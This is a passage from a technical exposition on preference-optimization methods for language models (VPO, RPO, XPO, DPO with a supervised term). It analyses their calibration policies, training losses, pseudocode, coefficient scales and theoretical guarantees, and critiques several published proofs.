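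The abstract of their paper makes a broader claim, that existing bonuses bias exploration toward responses the reference model already favors. Under the KL penalty that VPO uses, their own derivation gives a constant, which has no such bias. They derive the bias for other penalties in the family of α-divergences, which measure the difference between two distributions in other ways. Calibration changes the conclusion there too. If π_cal is the reference policy, then for any such penalty

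J\*(r) ≥ J(r, π_ref) = E_ref[r] = 0,

because the best policy does at least as well as the reference and the reference pays no penalty. A reward whose best policy is the reference itself has a calibrated value of exactly zero, the lowest possible. Maximizing the calibrated value therefore cannot favor staying at the reference, although, as the example with c showed, it may leave in an unhelpful direction.

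### When the bonus favors unfamiliar responses

Li and colleagues object to the derivation but accept VPO as implemented, because the approximations made in practice had already replaced the constant bonus with one that varies. They propose a family of bonuses, the general exploratory bonus, and count the implemented versions of VPO, XPO and *Self-Exploring Language Models* as valid members.

Membership rests on a condition for optimism. Write π_s for the mixture of policies that produced the past responses, and B for the bonus. The condition is that

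∂/∂π_s(y|x) [∂B/∂π(y|x)] < 0.

The inner derivative measures how strongly the bonus rewards a small increase in the probability of y. The condition requires this incentive to be weaker for responses that past policies produced often than for rare ones. Since π_s is hard to compute, Li and colleagues use the reference policy in its place in their analysis.

Their test is easy to apply to VPO. In terms of the policy, the calibrated value is −β · E_cal[log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x))], so for a single prompt the inner derivative is −β · π_cal(y|x)/π(y|x). Past sampling can enter this expression only through π_cal. The left-hand side of the condition is therefore

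−(β/π(y|x)) · ∂π_cal(y|x)/∂π_s(y|x),

and its sign depends on how the calibration policy relates to past sampling.

If π_cal equals π_s, the result is −β/π(y|x), which is negative, so the condition holds. If π_cal is fixed regardless of what past policies produced, the result is zero and the strict inequality fails, even though Li and colleagues describe π_cal as fixed when they include VPO in their family. If π_cal gives more weight to responses that past policies rarely produced, the result is positive and the bonus discourages exploration. The last row of the table is an extreme case, where π_cal puts all its probability on the one response that nobody has compared.

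Calibrating to the reference policy satisfies the condition when π_ref replaces π_s, which represents past sampling. In the three-response example, however, the reference produces c a third of the time while the comparisons never include it, and small training steps then lower c's probability. Calibrating to a and b, the responses that annotators compared, raises it. The condition also describes incentives at only one point and treats each probability as if it could change alone. Because probabilities sum to one, whether a response gains probability depends on whether π(y|x) exceeds π_cal(y|x), which the condition does not test.

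### Choosing a calibration policy in practice

For fixed data, Cen and colleagues suggest using either the reference policy or the distribution of preferred responses as the baseline. Liu and colleagues choose preferred responses because the data must cover the baseline policy. Their measure of coverage compares two errors in a candidate reward. The first is its error in the average reward difference between the target policy's responses and the baseline's, and the second is its typical error in the reward differences between responses that annotators compared. Coverage is adequate if the first error cannot be large when the second is small.

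Suppose the target policy in the example always returns a. If the baseline returns a and b equally often, the first error is at most half the second. If the baseline ever returns c, a reward can be exactly right about a and b but wrong about the difference between a and c, so the ratio of the first error to the second has no upper bound. This agrees with the table, where pessimism suppresses the unseen response only if π_cal leaves it out.

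In the online setting, Cen and colleagues' bound on regret grows with √κ, where κ is the largest value of π_cal(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) over all prompts and responses. Calibrating to the reference policy gives κ = 1, its minimum, but calibrating to one specific text per prompt can make κ enormous. If that text has 100 tokens (the word pieces a language model produces) and the reference policy gives each a probability of one half, the whole text has probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰ and κ is about 10³⁰, which makes the bound too large to be useful. The reference policy also satisfies the coverage requirement when enough comparisons are drawn from it, so on theoretical grounds it is the safer choice online, despite the trap described above.

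In the offline language-model experiments, Cen and colleagues calibrated to the correct answers of a multiple-choice test, which were always the preferred responses in their comparisons. In the online experiments, they calibrated to the rejected responses that the policy had produced during training. They did not use the reference policy or any other smooth distribution in either case.

Li and colleagues object to the online choice of π_cal. They read π_cal as an ideal distribution that happens to satisfy E_cal[r] = 0, is inaccessible in practice, and is replaced by rejected responses that do not satisfy the condition. This reverses the definition, in which Cen and colleagues choose π_cal first and then shift the rewards to meet the condition. Such a shift is possible for any distribution, including one made up of rejected responses. Those responses can be poor and still have an average reward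 of zero, because the condition only sets the zero point of the reward scale.

A stronger objection is that the online guarantee does not cover the version Cen and colleagues tested on language models. Their proof assumes that π_cal is fixed and "independent of the algorithm", and it compares rewards from all rounds at a single zero point. The tested version instead uses rejected responses from the current policy, which change as training proceeds and depend on both the algorithm and the annotators' choices. Perhaps one could extend the proof, since regret does not depend on the zero point and one may shift the true reward anew in each round, but the published argument does not do this.

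In the optimism test, by contrast, the moving distribution is an advantage. Rejected responses come from past policies, so π_cal tends to rise and fall with π_s, and the bonus moves probability away from responses that the policy has already tried and annotators disliked. Li and colleagues apply their bonuses only to rejected responses, which avoids lowering the probability of preferred ones, and this raised the win rate in all nine settings they compared. Their other justification, that rejected responses lie in rarely sampled regions, does not follow, because both responses in a pair come from the same policy and losing a comparison does not make a response rare.

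## Turning the objective into a training loss

The calibrated value still contains Z(r, x), a sum over every text the model could write. Estimating this sum by averaging exp(r/β) over responses sampled from the reference policy works poorly. With β = 0.1, a response whose reward is higher by 1 counts e¹⁰ (about 22,000) times as much, so a few rare responses would dominate the average. Cen and colleagues avoid the sum by rewriting the value term as an average log-probability, which is easy to compute for a language model.

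### From log Z to a log-probability

Rearranging the reward formula from the derivation of DPO gives, for every response y,

r(x, y) − β log(π_r(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) = β log Z(r, x).

The right-hand side does not contain y, so the left-hand side is the same number for every response to x. By definition, J\*(r) averages the left-hand side over responses from π_r, and averaging over responses from π_cal therefore gives the same result:

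J\*(r) = E[β log Z(r, x)]

= E_cal[r(x, y) − β log(π_r(y|x)/π_ref(y|x))]

= E_cal[r] − β · E_cal[log(π_r(y|x)/π_ref(y|x))]

= −β · E_cal[log(π_r(y|x)/π_ref(y|x))].

Only the last step uses the condition E_cal[r] = 0.

The result holds in the earlier three-response example. With β = 1 and the reference policy as π_cal, pessimism gave rewards of about 0.50, −0.60 and 0.10. The average of exp(r) over the three responses is 1.10, and its logarithm is 0.10. The policy's probabilities are 1.5, 0.5 and 1 times those of the reference, and the negative of the average logarithm of these ratios is also 0.10.

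The two middle lines of Cen and colleagues' derivation have log Z where they should have β log Z. The final line is correct. Code based on the middle lines would make the term ten times too large at β = 0.1.

Replacing π_r with π_cal also simplifies training. Since π_r is the policy being trained, each update changes the distribution of responses in an average over π_r, and the gradient has to account for that. With a fixed π_cal, one can sample responses, compute their log-probabilities under π_r and differentiate.

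Adding and subtracting log π_cal gives another form of the value term:

J\*(r) = β · [KL(π_cal ‖ π_r) − KL(π_cal ‖ π_ref)],

where both divergences average over prompts. A reward thus has a high value when its best policy is farther from π_cal than the reference policy is. The second divergence does not depend on r, so training changes only the first.

### The loss under each sign

Substituting the result into ℓ(r, D) − s · α · J\*(r), and replacing r in the preference loss with the implicit reward as in DPO, gives

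DPO loss + s · α · β · E_cal[log π(y|x)].

The added term omits log π_ref because it is constant during training. The restriction on rewards also disappears, because every policy is optimal for some reward that satisfies it.

In the offline setting, s = −1, so minimizing the loss raises the likelihood of responses from π_cal, which is the same as adding the penalty αβ · KL(π_cal ‖ π) to DPO. In the online setting, s = +1, so minimizing the loss lowers their likelihood and pushes the policy away from π_cal.

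If π_cal is the reference policy, the offline penalty is KL(π_ref ‖ π), whereas the KL term in J is KL(π ‖ π_ref). The two can differ greatly. Suppose the reference policy produces two responses equally often and the trained policy produces only one of them. Then KL(π ‖ π_ref) is log 2, about 0.69, while KL(π_ref ‖ π) is infinite. The usual KL penalty is therefore limited when the policy stops producing a response, but offline VPO keeps some probability on every response that π_cal can produce.

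### What the gradient changes

For one comparison, the gradient of the DPO loss is

−β · w · [∇log π(y₊|x) − ∇log π(y₋|x)],

where w is σ of the rejected response's implicit reward minus the preferred one's. It is close to 1 when the policy ranks the pair wrongly and close to 0 when it ranks the pair correctly by a wide margin. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) separates this gradient into an upward push on the preferred response and a downward push on the rejected one. Both have the same weight.

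Liu and colleagues use this formula to explain why changing β cannot replace the added term. For a single comparison, β changes the gradient's length but not its direction. Over a whole dataset, β also changes each comparison's weight, which can change the direction of the total gradient. But the total is still a positively weighted sum of the same differences between preferred and rejected responses.

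The value term adds s · α · β · E_cal[∇log π(y|x)], which need not be such a sum. Suppose a dataset has N comparisons and π_cal is the distribution of its preferred responses. Each comparison then contributes the following to the offline gradient:

−β · [(w + α/N) ∇log π(y₊|x) − w ∇log π(y₋|x)].

With N = 10,000 and α = 100, the extra weight α/N is 0.01. At the start of training w is 0.5, so the upward push is 2% stronger than under DPO. Once the preferred response leads by more than about 4.6 in implicit reward, w falls below 0.01 and the added push is larger than DPO's. The extra weight stays at 0.01 even when the DPO gradient has almost vanished.

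This changes what happens to the preferred response's own probability. The DPO loss depends only on the gap between two log-ratios, which can widen while both fall. Responses to the same prompt often share wording, so a step that makes the rejected one less likely can make the preferred one less likely too. According to the documentation for Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer*, in practice DPO typically widens the gap by suppressing rejected responses, not by making preferred ones more likely. In *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024) found that the log-probability of preferred solutions to grade-school math problems fell during plain DPO and rose when they added a supervised term.

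In the online setting, calibrating to rejected responses gives

−β · [w ∇log π(y₊|x) − (w + α/N) ∇log π(y₋|x)].

The extra weight now pushes rejected responses down, and the probability they lose moves to other responses. In a policy with one adjustable score per response, the added term raises every other response's score in proportion to that response's current probability. A response with a probability of one in a million therefore gains almost nothing at first. The term is not directed at any particular untried response. In a language model, shared parameters spread the change differently, and the loss does not control which responses gain probability.

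### Pseudocode and the scale of α

```
inputs: policy π, frozen reference π_ref, β, α,
        sign s (+1 online, −1 offline), comparisons D

define logp(π, x, y) = sum over the tokens of y of
        log π(token | x, earlier tokens)

repeat:
    if online:
        draw prompts, and two responses to each from π
        ask annotators which response is better
        add the results to D
    N = number of comparisons in D
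    draw a batch of (x, y₊, y₋) from D
    draw a batch of (x′, y′), with y′ from π_cal
    h = β · [logp(π, x, y₊) − logp(π_ref, x, y₊)
             − logp(π, x, y₋) + logp(π_ref, x, y₋)]
    loss = mean(−log σ(h)) + s · (α/N) · β · mean(logp(π, x′, y′))
    take a gradient step on loss
```

The calibration batch requires little extra work. If π_cal is the distribution of preferred or rejected responses, the developer already has the texts. If it is the reference policy, which never changes, the developer can generate responses once and store them. The added term needs log-probabilities only from the policy being trained. In their online summarization experiment, Cen and colleagues stored labeled comparisons in a buffer and drew from it for the exploration term. XPO instead compares one response from the current policy with one from the reference policy, and also uses the reference policy's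 response in its exploration term.

The factor α/N appears because the pseudocode averages the preference loss, while the definition of α assumes a sum. Dividing the whole loss by N leaves its minimizer unchanged, so α has to be divided by N too. Published coefficients follow several conventions:

| Method | Preference loss | Added term | Equivalent VPO strength α |
|---|---|---|---|
| VPO | Sum | αβ × average of log π | α |
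| RPO | Average over N comparisons | ηβ × average of log π | ηN |
| XPO | Sum over t comparisons | a × sum of log π over t reference responses | at/β |
| Pang and colleagues | One comparison at a time | a × log π divided by response length | aN/(β × length) |

The table omits the sign. Its last row is exact only if all responses have the same length, because dividing by length gives each token of a short response more weight than each token of a long one. This division does not follow from the derivation of VPO.

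These conversions can be large. Pang and colleagues used a = 1 and β = 0.1 with up to about 60,000 pairs. For solutions of 200 tokens, this corresponds to α = 3,000, about twelve times the √N used in the offline theory of VPO. Cen and colleagues list values of α for their language-model experiments but don't state whether the code sums or averages the preference loss, so the same α could correspond to strengths that differ by a factor of N.

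Averaging matters especially in online training, where N keeps growing. If a developer holds the coefficient of an averaged loss constant, the equivalent α grows in proportion to the data, which violates Kumar and Becker's condition that the bias become negligible relative to the evidence. Cen and colleagues instead divided the coefficient by √(1 + training steps) in their summarization runs. XPO uses a constant coefficient, but in its theory that constant is set for a number of rounds planned in advance.

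### The same loss, token by token

A language model writes a response one token at a time, which raises the question of whether VPO should assign rewards to tokens instead of complete responses. Cen and colleagues show that this leads to the same loss. Let s_i be the prompt followed by the first i tokens of the response, and let a_i be the next token. Let V(s) be the highest KL-regularized value obtainable from s onward. The best policy then satisfies

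r(s_i, a_i) = β log(π_r(a_i|s_i)/π_ref(a_i|s_i)) + V(s_i) − V(s_(i+1)).

Summing over the tokens cancels every V except the one at the prompt, since the value after the last token is zero. The log-ratios of the tokens add up to the log-ratio of the whole response, so

Σ r(s_i, a_i) = β log(π_r(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + V(x).

V(x) now replaces β log Z(r, x). Because V(x) is the same for every response to a prompt, one can again average under π_cal and use calibration to remove the reward. The code does not change, because it already sums token log-probabilities.

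The cancellation works because the next state is the current text plus the chosen token. Xie and colleagues point out that the identity no longer holds for each response separately when the next state is partly random. This could happen, for example, if a model receives unpredictable output from a tool partway through its response. The loss would then need a new derivation.

### Where the signs differ in difficulty

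The two versions differ by one sign in the code but lead to different optimization problems. The contrast is clearest for log-linear policies, in which

π_θ(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(φ(x, y)·θ/β)/Z,

with fixed features φ and adjustable parameters θ. In the preference loss, h is linear in θ, and −log σ(h) is therefore convex, meaning that any local minimum is a global one. The value term contains β log Z, which is convex too. The offline loss adds the two convex functions and is itself convex. The online loss subtracts one from the other, and a difference of convex functions can have several separate minima.

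The curvature of the loss shows when this happens. Along a direction v in parameter space, it is

Σ σ(h)(1 − σ(h)) · (v·Δφ)² − s · (α/β) · Var(v·φ),

where Δφ is the difference in features between the two responses in a comparison, and Var is the variance over the policy's responses, averaged over prompts. Offline, both parts are nonnegative. Online, the loss stays convex only where the comparisons contribute more curvature than the value term removes. In the earlier two-response example, this simply required more than α comparisons. If the comparisons contain no information about a direction, the sum is zero, and the loss curves downward wherever the policy's responses vary in that direction. These are the directions that optimism is meant to explore. This also explains why the online version of the three-response example had two optima.

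Xie and colleagues also attribute XPO's nonconvexity to its optimistic term. They expect optimization to become harder as β approaches zero, and note that the loss becomes convex when β is large relative to the range of rewards. The formula is consistent with both points if the comparisons cover every direction. Their guarantee assumes that the algorithm finds the minimizer in each round, but gradient descent may fail to do so at the small values of β where exploration matters most.

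Neither version is convex for a neural network, but the offline loss is still bounded below by zero, because −log σ(h) and −log π(y|x) are both nonnegative. The online loss can fall without limit as the probability of a calibration response approaches zero. The theory excludes this by bounding every reward between −C and C, which keeps log(π_r/π_ref) between −2C/β and 2C/β. With C = 1 and β = 0.1, a probability can change by a factor of up to e²⁰, or about 500 million. The loss in the VPO paper includes no such bound, so an implementation has to add one or rely on a small α and a limited number of training steps.

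### Other names and use in practice

When π_cal consists of the preferred responses, the offline VPO loss is the DPO loss plus the supervised loss (negative log-likelihood) that developers already use to train models on example answers. Liu and colleagues tested RPO in this form.

DPO-Positive, which Arka Pal and colleagues proposed in February 2024, is similar, but it adds a penalty only when the preferred response becomes less likely than under the reference policy. The penalty also sits inside the logistic function, so its influence fades once the policy fits the comparison well. VPO's supervised term stays active even when the preferred response is at least as likely as under the reference policy and the policy fits the comparison well.

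Pang and colleagues proposed DPO plus a supervised loss in April 2024, a month before the VPO and RPO papers, but did not derive it from pessimism. They sampled 30 solutions to each math problem from a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model, paired correct solutions with incorrect ones, and trained on the pairs. One round raised accuracy from 55.6% to 73.1%. Plain DPO on the same pairs reached 61.8%, and supervised training on correct solutions alone reached 65.2%. The combination did better than either part, but this does not establish that pessimism is the reason, because imitating solutions with correct final answers is useful in itself.

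Their procedure also differs from VPO's rule for choosing the sign. They generated new pairs in each of four rounds but kept raising the likelihood of preferred responses, which VPO does only in the offline setting. Accuracy rose by 17.5, 4.9, 3.1 and 0.5 percentage points in successive rounds, reaching 81.6%. They attribute the slowdown to reusing the same problems, and did not test the optimistic sign.

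Developers have used the same combination in released models. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta added a negative log-likelihood term on preferred responses to DPO, with a coefficient of 0.2, to preserve the format of answers and keep preferred responses from becoming less likely. *Atla Selene Mini* (2025) describes an 8-billion-parameter model trained to evaluate other models' answers. Its developers tried coefficients of 0.5 and 1 and chose 1. They applied the term only to preferred responses to avoid making poor ones more likely. These cases show that the offline loss is practical, but the developers' stated reasons for using it were stability and answer quality, not uncertainty about rewards.

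Software support is also better for the offline sign. An earlier version of the *TRL documentation* for Hugging Face's widely used training library lists an option, rpo_alpha, that adds the supervised loss. Swift, another training framework, has an option of the same name, which is recommended for stability. Current TRL users combine the loss types "sigmoid" (DPO) and "sft" (the supervised loss), and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) suggests a weight of 1 for each. A developer should check whether the library averages the supervised loss over tokens before copying a coefficient from a paper.

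For the online sign, Hugging Face's TRL library includes an *XPO Trainer*, which is marked experimental and has a default exploration weight of 0.00001. Giving the "sft" loss a negative weight would not reproduce the online VPO that Cen and colleagues tested. That loss uses the preferred response in each pair, so training would make that response less likely. Reproducing their version requires applying the term to rejected responses instead.

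## What is proved for fixed data

On a fixed dataset, VPO minimizes ℓ(r, D) + αJ\*(r), so its estimate r̂ cannot put the best achievable value far above the truth. The resulting policy can still be poor. Suppose β = 0.1 and a prompt has two responses, a and b, which the reference policy produces equally often and nobody has compared. Suppose also that only two reward functions are possible, one that gives 1 to a and 0 to b and one that does the reverse. Both have the same J\*, about 0.93, so the value term does not favor either. If the first is true and training selects the second, the estimate of J\* is exactly right, but the policy produces b more than 99.9% of the time and its expected reward is close to 0.

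If the candidate rewards also include every weighted average of the two, the lowest J\* is 0.5, and it belongs to the even average, which gives both responses 0.5. Pessimism therefore selects the even average, so the policy stays at the reference and earns 0.5 whichever reward is true. Both the guarantee for offline VPO and the main objection to it depend on whether the candidate rewards include such averages.

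### The saddle point

Write f(r, π) = ℓ(r, D) + αJ(r, π). VPO picks the reward r̂ that minimizes the maximum of f over policies, and π̂ is the policy that attains this maximum for r̂. Cen and colleagues prove that the pair is a saddle point, which means that for every reward r and every policy π,

f(r̂, π) ≤ f(r̂, π̂) ≤ f(r, π̂).

The left inequality holds by the definition of π̂. The right one means that r̂ also minimizes f when the policy is fixed at π̂. A small change in r̂ slightly changes the best policy, but because π̂ already maximizes f at r̂, the policy change has no first-order effect on the maximum. At r̂, the maximum over policies therefore has the same slope as f with the policy fixed at π̂. No small change in r̂ lowers the maximum, so f with π̂ fixed has no downward slope there either. Since f is convex in r, r̂ must then minimize it. This last step requires the class of rewards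 to be convex, meaning that it contains every weighted average of its members.

Setting r = r\* in the right inequality gives

J(r̂, π̂) − J(r\*, π̂) ≤ [ℓ(r\*, D) − ℓ(r̂, D)]/α.

The right-hand side is the same small quantity as in the earlier inequality for J\*, but the left-hand side is now the amount by which r̂ overstates the value of the trained policy. The inequality fails in the example with only two rewards, where the left side is about 1 and the right side is 0, but it holds when the averages are included.

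A saddle point also allows one to swap the order of optimization:

min over r of max over π of f(r, π) = max over π of min over r of f(r, π).

So π̂ is the policy with the highest worst-case score, where the score is J(r, π) + ℓ(r, D)/α. Standard pessimism fixes an allowance in advance and considers every reward whose loss is within that allowance of the minimum. VPO lets any reward serve as the worst case, but a poor fit to the data raises the score, which limits how poorly the worst-case reward for each policy can fit. Cen and colleagues therefore describe VPO as using a confidence set whose size depends on α and on the policy.

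The earlier two-response example shows how the size varies. In that example, response a has reward 0, response b won 4 of 10 comparisons, β = 1 and α = 2. The maximum-likelihood reward for b is −0.41.

| Policy | Worst-case reward of b | Increase in loss over the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Always a | −0.41 | 0 |
| The trained policy, b a third of the time | −0.69 | 0.10 |
| Always b | −1.39 | 1.05 |

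The set is larger for a policy that relies more on the uncertain response. For linear rewards and small shifts, the allowance is approximately α²u²/(2N), where u² = vᵀH⁻¹v, v is the difference between the average features of the policy and those of π_cal, and H is the average curvature of the loss per comparison. With α = √N, the allowance is u²/2, which does not depend on N. This matches the standard theory, in which the true reward's loss exceeds the minimum by an amount that hardly grows with the data.

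Cen and colleagues write the result as maximizing the worst-case value over this set, which is slightly inexact because the score also includes the loss divided by α. In the approximation, including this term halves the penalty, leaving the estimated value minus αu²/(2N). This penalty is quadratic in u, whereas a fixed allowance gives one proportional to u. VPO therefore penalizes well-covered policies less, and poorly covered ones more, than a fixed allowance would.

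### The guarantee for linear rewards

Cen and colleagues prove their offline theorem for rewards of the form φ(x, y)·θ, where φ is a fixed vector of d features with length at most 1 and θ is a parameter vector with length at most C. They assume that this convex class contains the true reward, that rewards average zero under π_cal, and that the N comparisons are independent.

Coverage enters through the matrix Σ_D, the average over comparisons of Δφ Δφᵀ, where Δφ is the difference in features between the two responses. For any vector v, define

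‖v‖_D = √(vᵀ(Σ_D + I/N)⁻¹v).

This norm is large when v points in a direction in which the compared responses hardly differ. If they do not differ at all in that direction, it equals √N times the length of v. With α = √N, the theorem states that with probability at least 1 − δ, up to a constant factor,

J\*(r\*) − J(r\*, π̂) ≤ (C₁ · ‖E\*[φ]‖_D + C₂)/√N,

where

C₁ = e^C · (√(d + log(1/δ)) + κ_D) + C,

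C₂ = e^C · κ_D² + C · κ_D + 1,

κ_D = ‖E_π̂[φ] − E_cal[φ]‖_D.

E\*[φ] is the average feature vector of π\*, the best policy for the true reward. If the norms stay bounded, four times as much data halves the suboptimality gap. Offline methods that estimate uncertainty explicitly achieve the same 1/√N rate.

The proof has four steps.

1. The gap is at most [J(r\*, π\*) − J(r̂, π\*)] + [J(r̂, π̂) − J(r\*, π̂)], that is, the amount by which r̂ undervalues the best policy plus the amount by which it overvalues the trained one. This holds because π̂ does at least as well as π\* under r̂.
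2. The undervaluation equals E\*[φ]·(θ\* − θ̂). The proof goes from θ\* to θ̂ by way of the maximum-likelihood estimate. A result by Zhu and colleagues puts that estimate within order e^C · √((d + log(1/δ))/N) of θ\*, measured by how much the two differ on the compared responses.
3. The value term moves the estimate from there to θ̂. Its gradient is α times the difference in features that κ_D measures, while the curvature of the loss is at least NΣ_D/(3 + e^C). The shift is therefore of order e^C · ακ_D/N, which is e^C · κ_D/√N when α = √N.
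4. The saddle-point inequality limits the overvaluation of π̂.

The factor e^C should be e^(2C), as in the paper's online analysis, because two rewards between −C and C can differ by up to 2C. The correction changes the constants but not the rate.

### Whose responses the data must cover

Cen and colleagues compare ‖E\*[φ]‖_D to the single-policy coverage measure of offline reinforcement learning. A single-policy guarantee requires the data to cover only the policy one hopes to match. Their theorem requires more, because κ_D measures how well the data cover the trained policy π̂, which nobody knows before training.

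Suppose that π̂ and π_cal differ by 0.1 in the average of one feature, and that this feature never differs between compared responses. Then κ_D is at least 0.1√N, and the term κ_D²/√N is at least 0.01√N. The term is therefore at least 1 with 10,000 comparisons and at least 10 with a million, so more data makes the bound worse. This can happen even if π\* and π_cal agree on that feature. Pessimism tends to bring π̂ and π_cal together in such a direction, but a limit on the rewards can stop this early. In the three-response example calibrated to a and b, the policy still gave c a probability of about 6%, although π_cal never produces it. The paper gives a general upper limit for κ_D, 4/(λ + 1/N), where λ is the smallest eigenvalue of Σ_D. This limit stays bounded as N grows only if the comparisons vary in every feature direction, which amounts to covering all policies.

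The κ_D² term is unnecessary. It enters because the fourth step of the published proof reverses the sign of the loss difference and so has to bound ℓ(r̂, D) − ℓ(r\*, D). With the correct sign, the difference is ℓ(r\*, D) − ℓ(r̂, D), which is at most the amount by which the true reward fits the data worse than the maximum-likelihood estimate. That amount is of order d up to logarithmic factors, so the overvaluation is of order d/√N, without κ_D.

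One can remove the remaining κ_D by using the worst-case property of π̂ directly. Since the worst-case score of π̂ is at least that of π\*,

J\*(r\*) − J(r\*, π̂) ≤ max over r of { J(r\*, π\*) − J(r, π\*) + [ℓ(r\*, D) − ℓ(r, D)]/α }.

The trained policy no longer appears on the right-hand side. That side can be large only if some reward substantially undervalues π\* and still fits the data almost as well as the true reward, which good coverage of π\* rules out. VPO with linear rewards therefore has a single-policy guarantee, though the argument differs from the published one.

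### The guarantee for general rewards

Liu and colleagues use this argument in their analysis of RPO, and it lets them drop the assumption of linearity. Their class may contain rewards of any form with values between 0 and R, provided that it includes the true one. The theoretical version of RPO picks the policy π that maximizes the minimum over r of

η · (E_π[r] − E_base[r] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)) + average preference loss.

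E_base averages over responses from the baseline policy, RPO's counterpart to π_cal. A candidate reward has an error on π, measured relative to the baseline, and a root-mean-square error on the compared responses. The coverage coefficient C_π is the largest possible ratio of the first error to the second. The theorem requires C_π to be finite only for the comparison policy π.

Consider a reward whose root-mean-square error on the compared responses is Δ. It can undervalue π, relative to the baseline, by at most C_πΔ. But it also fits the data worse than the truth, by at least 2Δ²/(1 + e^R)⁴ per comparison, minus a sampling error of 3 log(𝒩/δ)/N. Here 𝒩 is the covering number, the number of rewards needed to approximate every member of the class closely. Taking the most damaging Δ gives a gap of at most

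C_π²(1 + e^R)⁴η/8 + 3 log(𝒩/δ)/(ηN) + β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The first term is the cost of pessimism, which grows with η. The second grows as η shrinks, because weak pessimism leaves more overestimates in place. Liu and colleagues balance the two with

η = √(24 log(𝒩/δ)/N)/(1 + e^R)² and β = 1/√N.

With probability at least 1 − δ, the expected true reward of the trained policy then falls short of π's by at most

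[√6 · (1 + e^R)² · (C_π² + 1) · √log(𝒩/δ) + 4 KL(π ‖ π_ref)]/(4√N).

The proof in their appendix omits the factor (1 + e^R)² from η, but the bound requires it. This theorem, unlike the one for VPO, measures reward without subtracting the KL penalty, so β has to shrink as the data grow. A corollary shows that for new prompts, the bound relative to the best policy grows by at most a factor of k if no prompt is more than k times as likely in use as in training.

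The main term grows with the square of the coverage coefficient C_π because η does not depend on C_π. Someone who knew C_π in advance could divide η by it, and the main term would then grow only in proportion to C_π. The quadratic penalty above involves the same trade-off.

The recommended strength of pessimism scales the same way in both theories. By the earlier conversion, α = ηN, so η of order 1/√N means α of order √N. With N = 10,000, η = 0.01 corresponds to α = 100, or 0.01 per comparison.

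This agreement concerns only the rate. For a class of a million rewards, with N = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, the formula gives η = 0.0145, or α = 145, when R = 1, and α = 0.09 when R = 5. The guarantees are weak at this sample size. Even with C_π = 1 and no KL term, the bound is 0.69 when R = 1 and above 1,000 when R = 5, while the most a policy can lose is 1 and 5, respectively.

Some of this is slack in the proof. The proof takes the smallest slope of σ between −R and R to be 1/(1 + e^R)², which produces the factor (1 + e^R)². The actual minimum is e^R times larger. Using it would lower the second figure to about 7.6, which is still uninformative.

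### From the worst case to the trainable loss

The theorem for general rewards applies to a policy that maximizes a worst case over rewards. Nobody trains a language model that way, because it would require searching for the worst reward for every candidate policy. Developers instead use DPO plus imitation, a loss derived by first maximizing over policies, which has a closed-form solution, and then minimizing over rewards. The theorem applies to a policy trained with this loss only if both orders lead to the same policy.

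Liu and colleagues prove that they do if the class of rewards is compact and f is convex-like on it. Convex-like means that for any two rewards r₁ and r₂ in the class and any weight w between 0 and 1, the class also contains a reward r₃ with

f(r₃, π) ≤ w · f(r₁, π) + (1 − w) · f(r₂, π) for every policy π.

The same r₃ must work for every policy. Ky Fan's 1953 minimax theorem then implies that the two optimal values are equal. The KL penalty makes the best policy for each reward unique, so the trained policy also solves the worst-case problem.

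Every convex class meets the condition, since r₃ can be the weighted average of r₁ and r₂. The two-reward class in the opening example does not. With w = ½, the condition requires r₃(a) ≤ 0.5 for the policy that always returns a, and r₃(b) ≤ 0.5 for the policy that always returns b. Each of the two rewards violates one of these bounds.

Neural networks of a fixed size generally do not form a convex class either. Averaging the weights of two networks does not average their outputs, and computing the averaged output may take a larger network. The same problem arises for policies. If two language models π₁ and π₂ encode two implicit rewards, the average of those rewards corresponds to the policy proportional to

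π₁(y|x)^w · π₂(y|x)^(1−w),

normalized over all complete responses. There is no reason to expect a model of the same architecture and size to represent this distribution exactly. A large model may come close, but the theorems do not cover approximate convexity.

This problem is separate from the nonconvexity of the loss in a network's weights, because even an optimizer that found the exact minimum could return a policy without the worst-case guarantee.

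### A case in which the guarantee fails

*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan et al., 2024) constructs a case where this happens. A simplified version has one prompt and four responses. Annotators compare n pairs of responses drawn from the reference policy, which produces a₀ half the time, a₁ and a₂ with probability 1/(2n) each, and a₃ otherwise. The class contains two rewards, which both give 0.5 to a₀ and 0 to a₃. One gives 1 to a₁ and 0 to a₂, and the other swaps those two values.

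With n = 1,000, there is about a 14% chance that neither a₁ nor a₂ appears in the data. The two rewards then fit the data equally well. They also have the same value relative to the reference policy, so the pessimistic term cannot distinguish between them at any α. If training selects the wrong one, then with β = 0.05 the policy puts about 96% of its probability on a worthless response that the reference produces with probability 1/2,000. Its average reward is about 0.02, whereas always returning a₀ would earn 0.5. The data cover a₀ well, so a method with a single-policy guarantee should nearly match that reward.

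A larger β would prevent this failure, so the full version adds a second prompt on which a large β increases the loss. Huang and colleagues prove that, for any α, with probability at least 6%, DPO plus imitation loses at least a fixed amount when β ≤ 1/(2 log n), and at least a constant divided by log n when β is larger. If the loss shrinks only like 1/log n, the data needed grows exponentially with the inverse of the target loss, rather than quadratically as at the usual 1/√n rate.

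The proof breaks the tie between the two rewards in the least favorable way, but a coin flip would only halve the chance of failure. The result depends more on the class containing only two rewards. If the class also contained their weighted averages, pessimism would choose the equally weighted one, and the policy in the simplified version would return a₀ about 99.8% of the time. The result rules out a single-policy guarantee for arbitrary classes. It does not show that large language models fail this way, since their classes are neither convex nor limited to two rewards. It also does not contradict the theorem for VPO, and Huang and colleagues point out that linear rewards have the required convexity. Their summary that DPO plus imitation is "insufficient to mitigate overoptimization" is best understood as a claim about what one can prove without convexity.

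XPO, which uses the opposite sign online, needs no such condition, because the optimistic inequality follows from the definition of r̂ in any class that contains the truth. The pessimistic proofs also need the saddle point.

### Replacing the KL penalty

Huang and colleagues trace the failure to the KL penalty, which they consider too weak. If rewards lie between 0 and R, the best policy under this penalty can multiply a response's probability by as much as e^(R/β), or about 22,000 when R = 1 and β = 0.1. They add a penalty based on the χ²-divergence, which limits the increase to the order of 1 + R/β, or 11 in the same case. Up to constants, this divergence equals

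K_π = E_π[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)].

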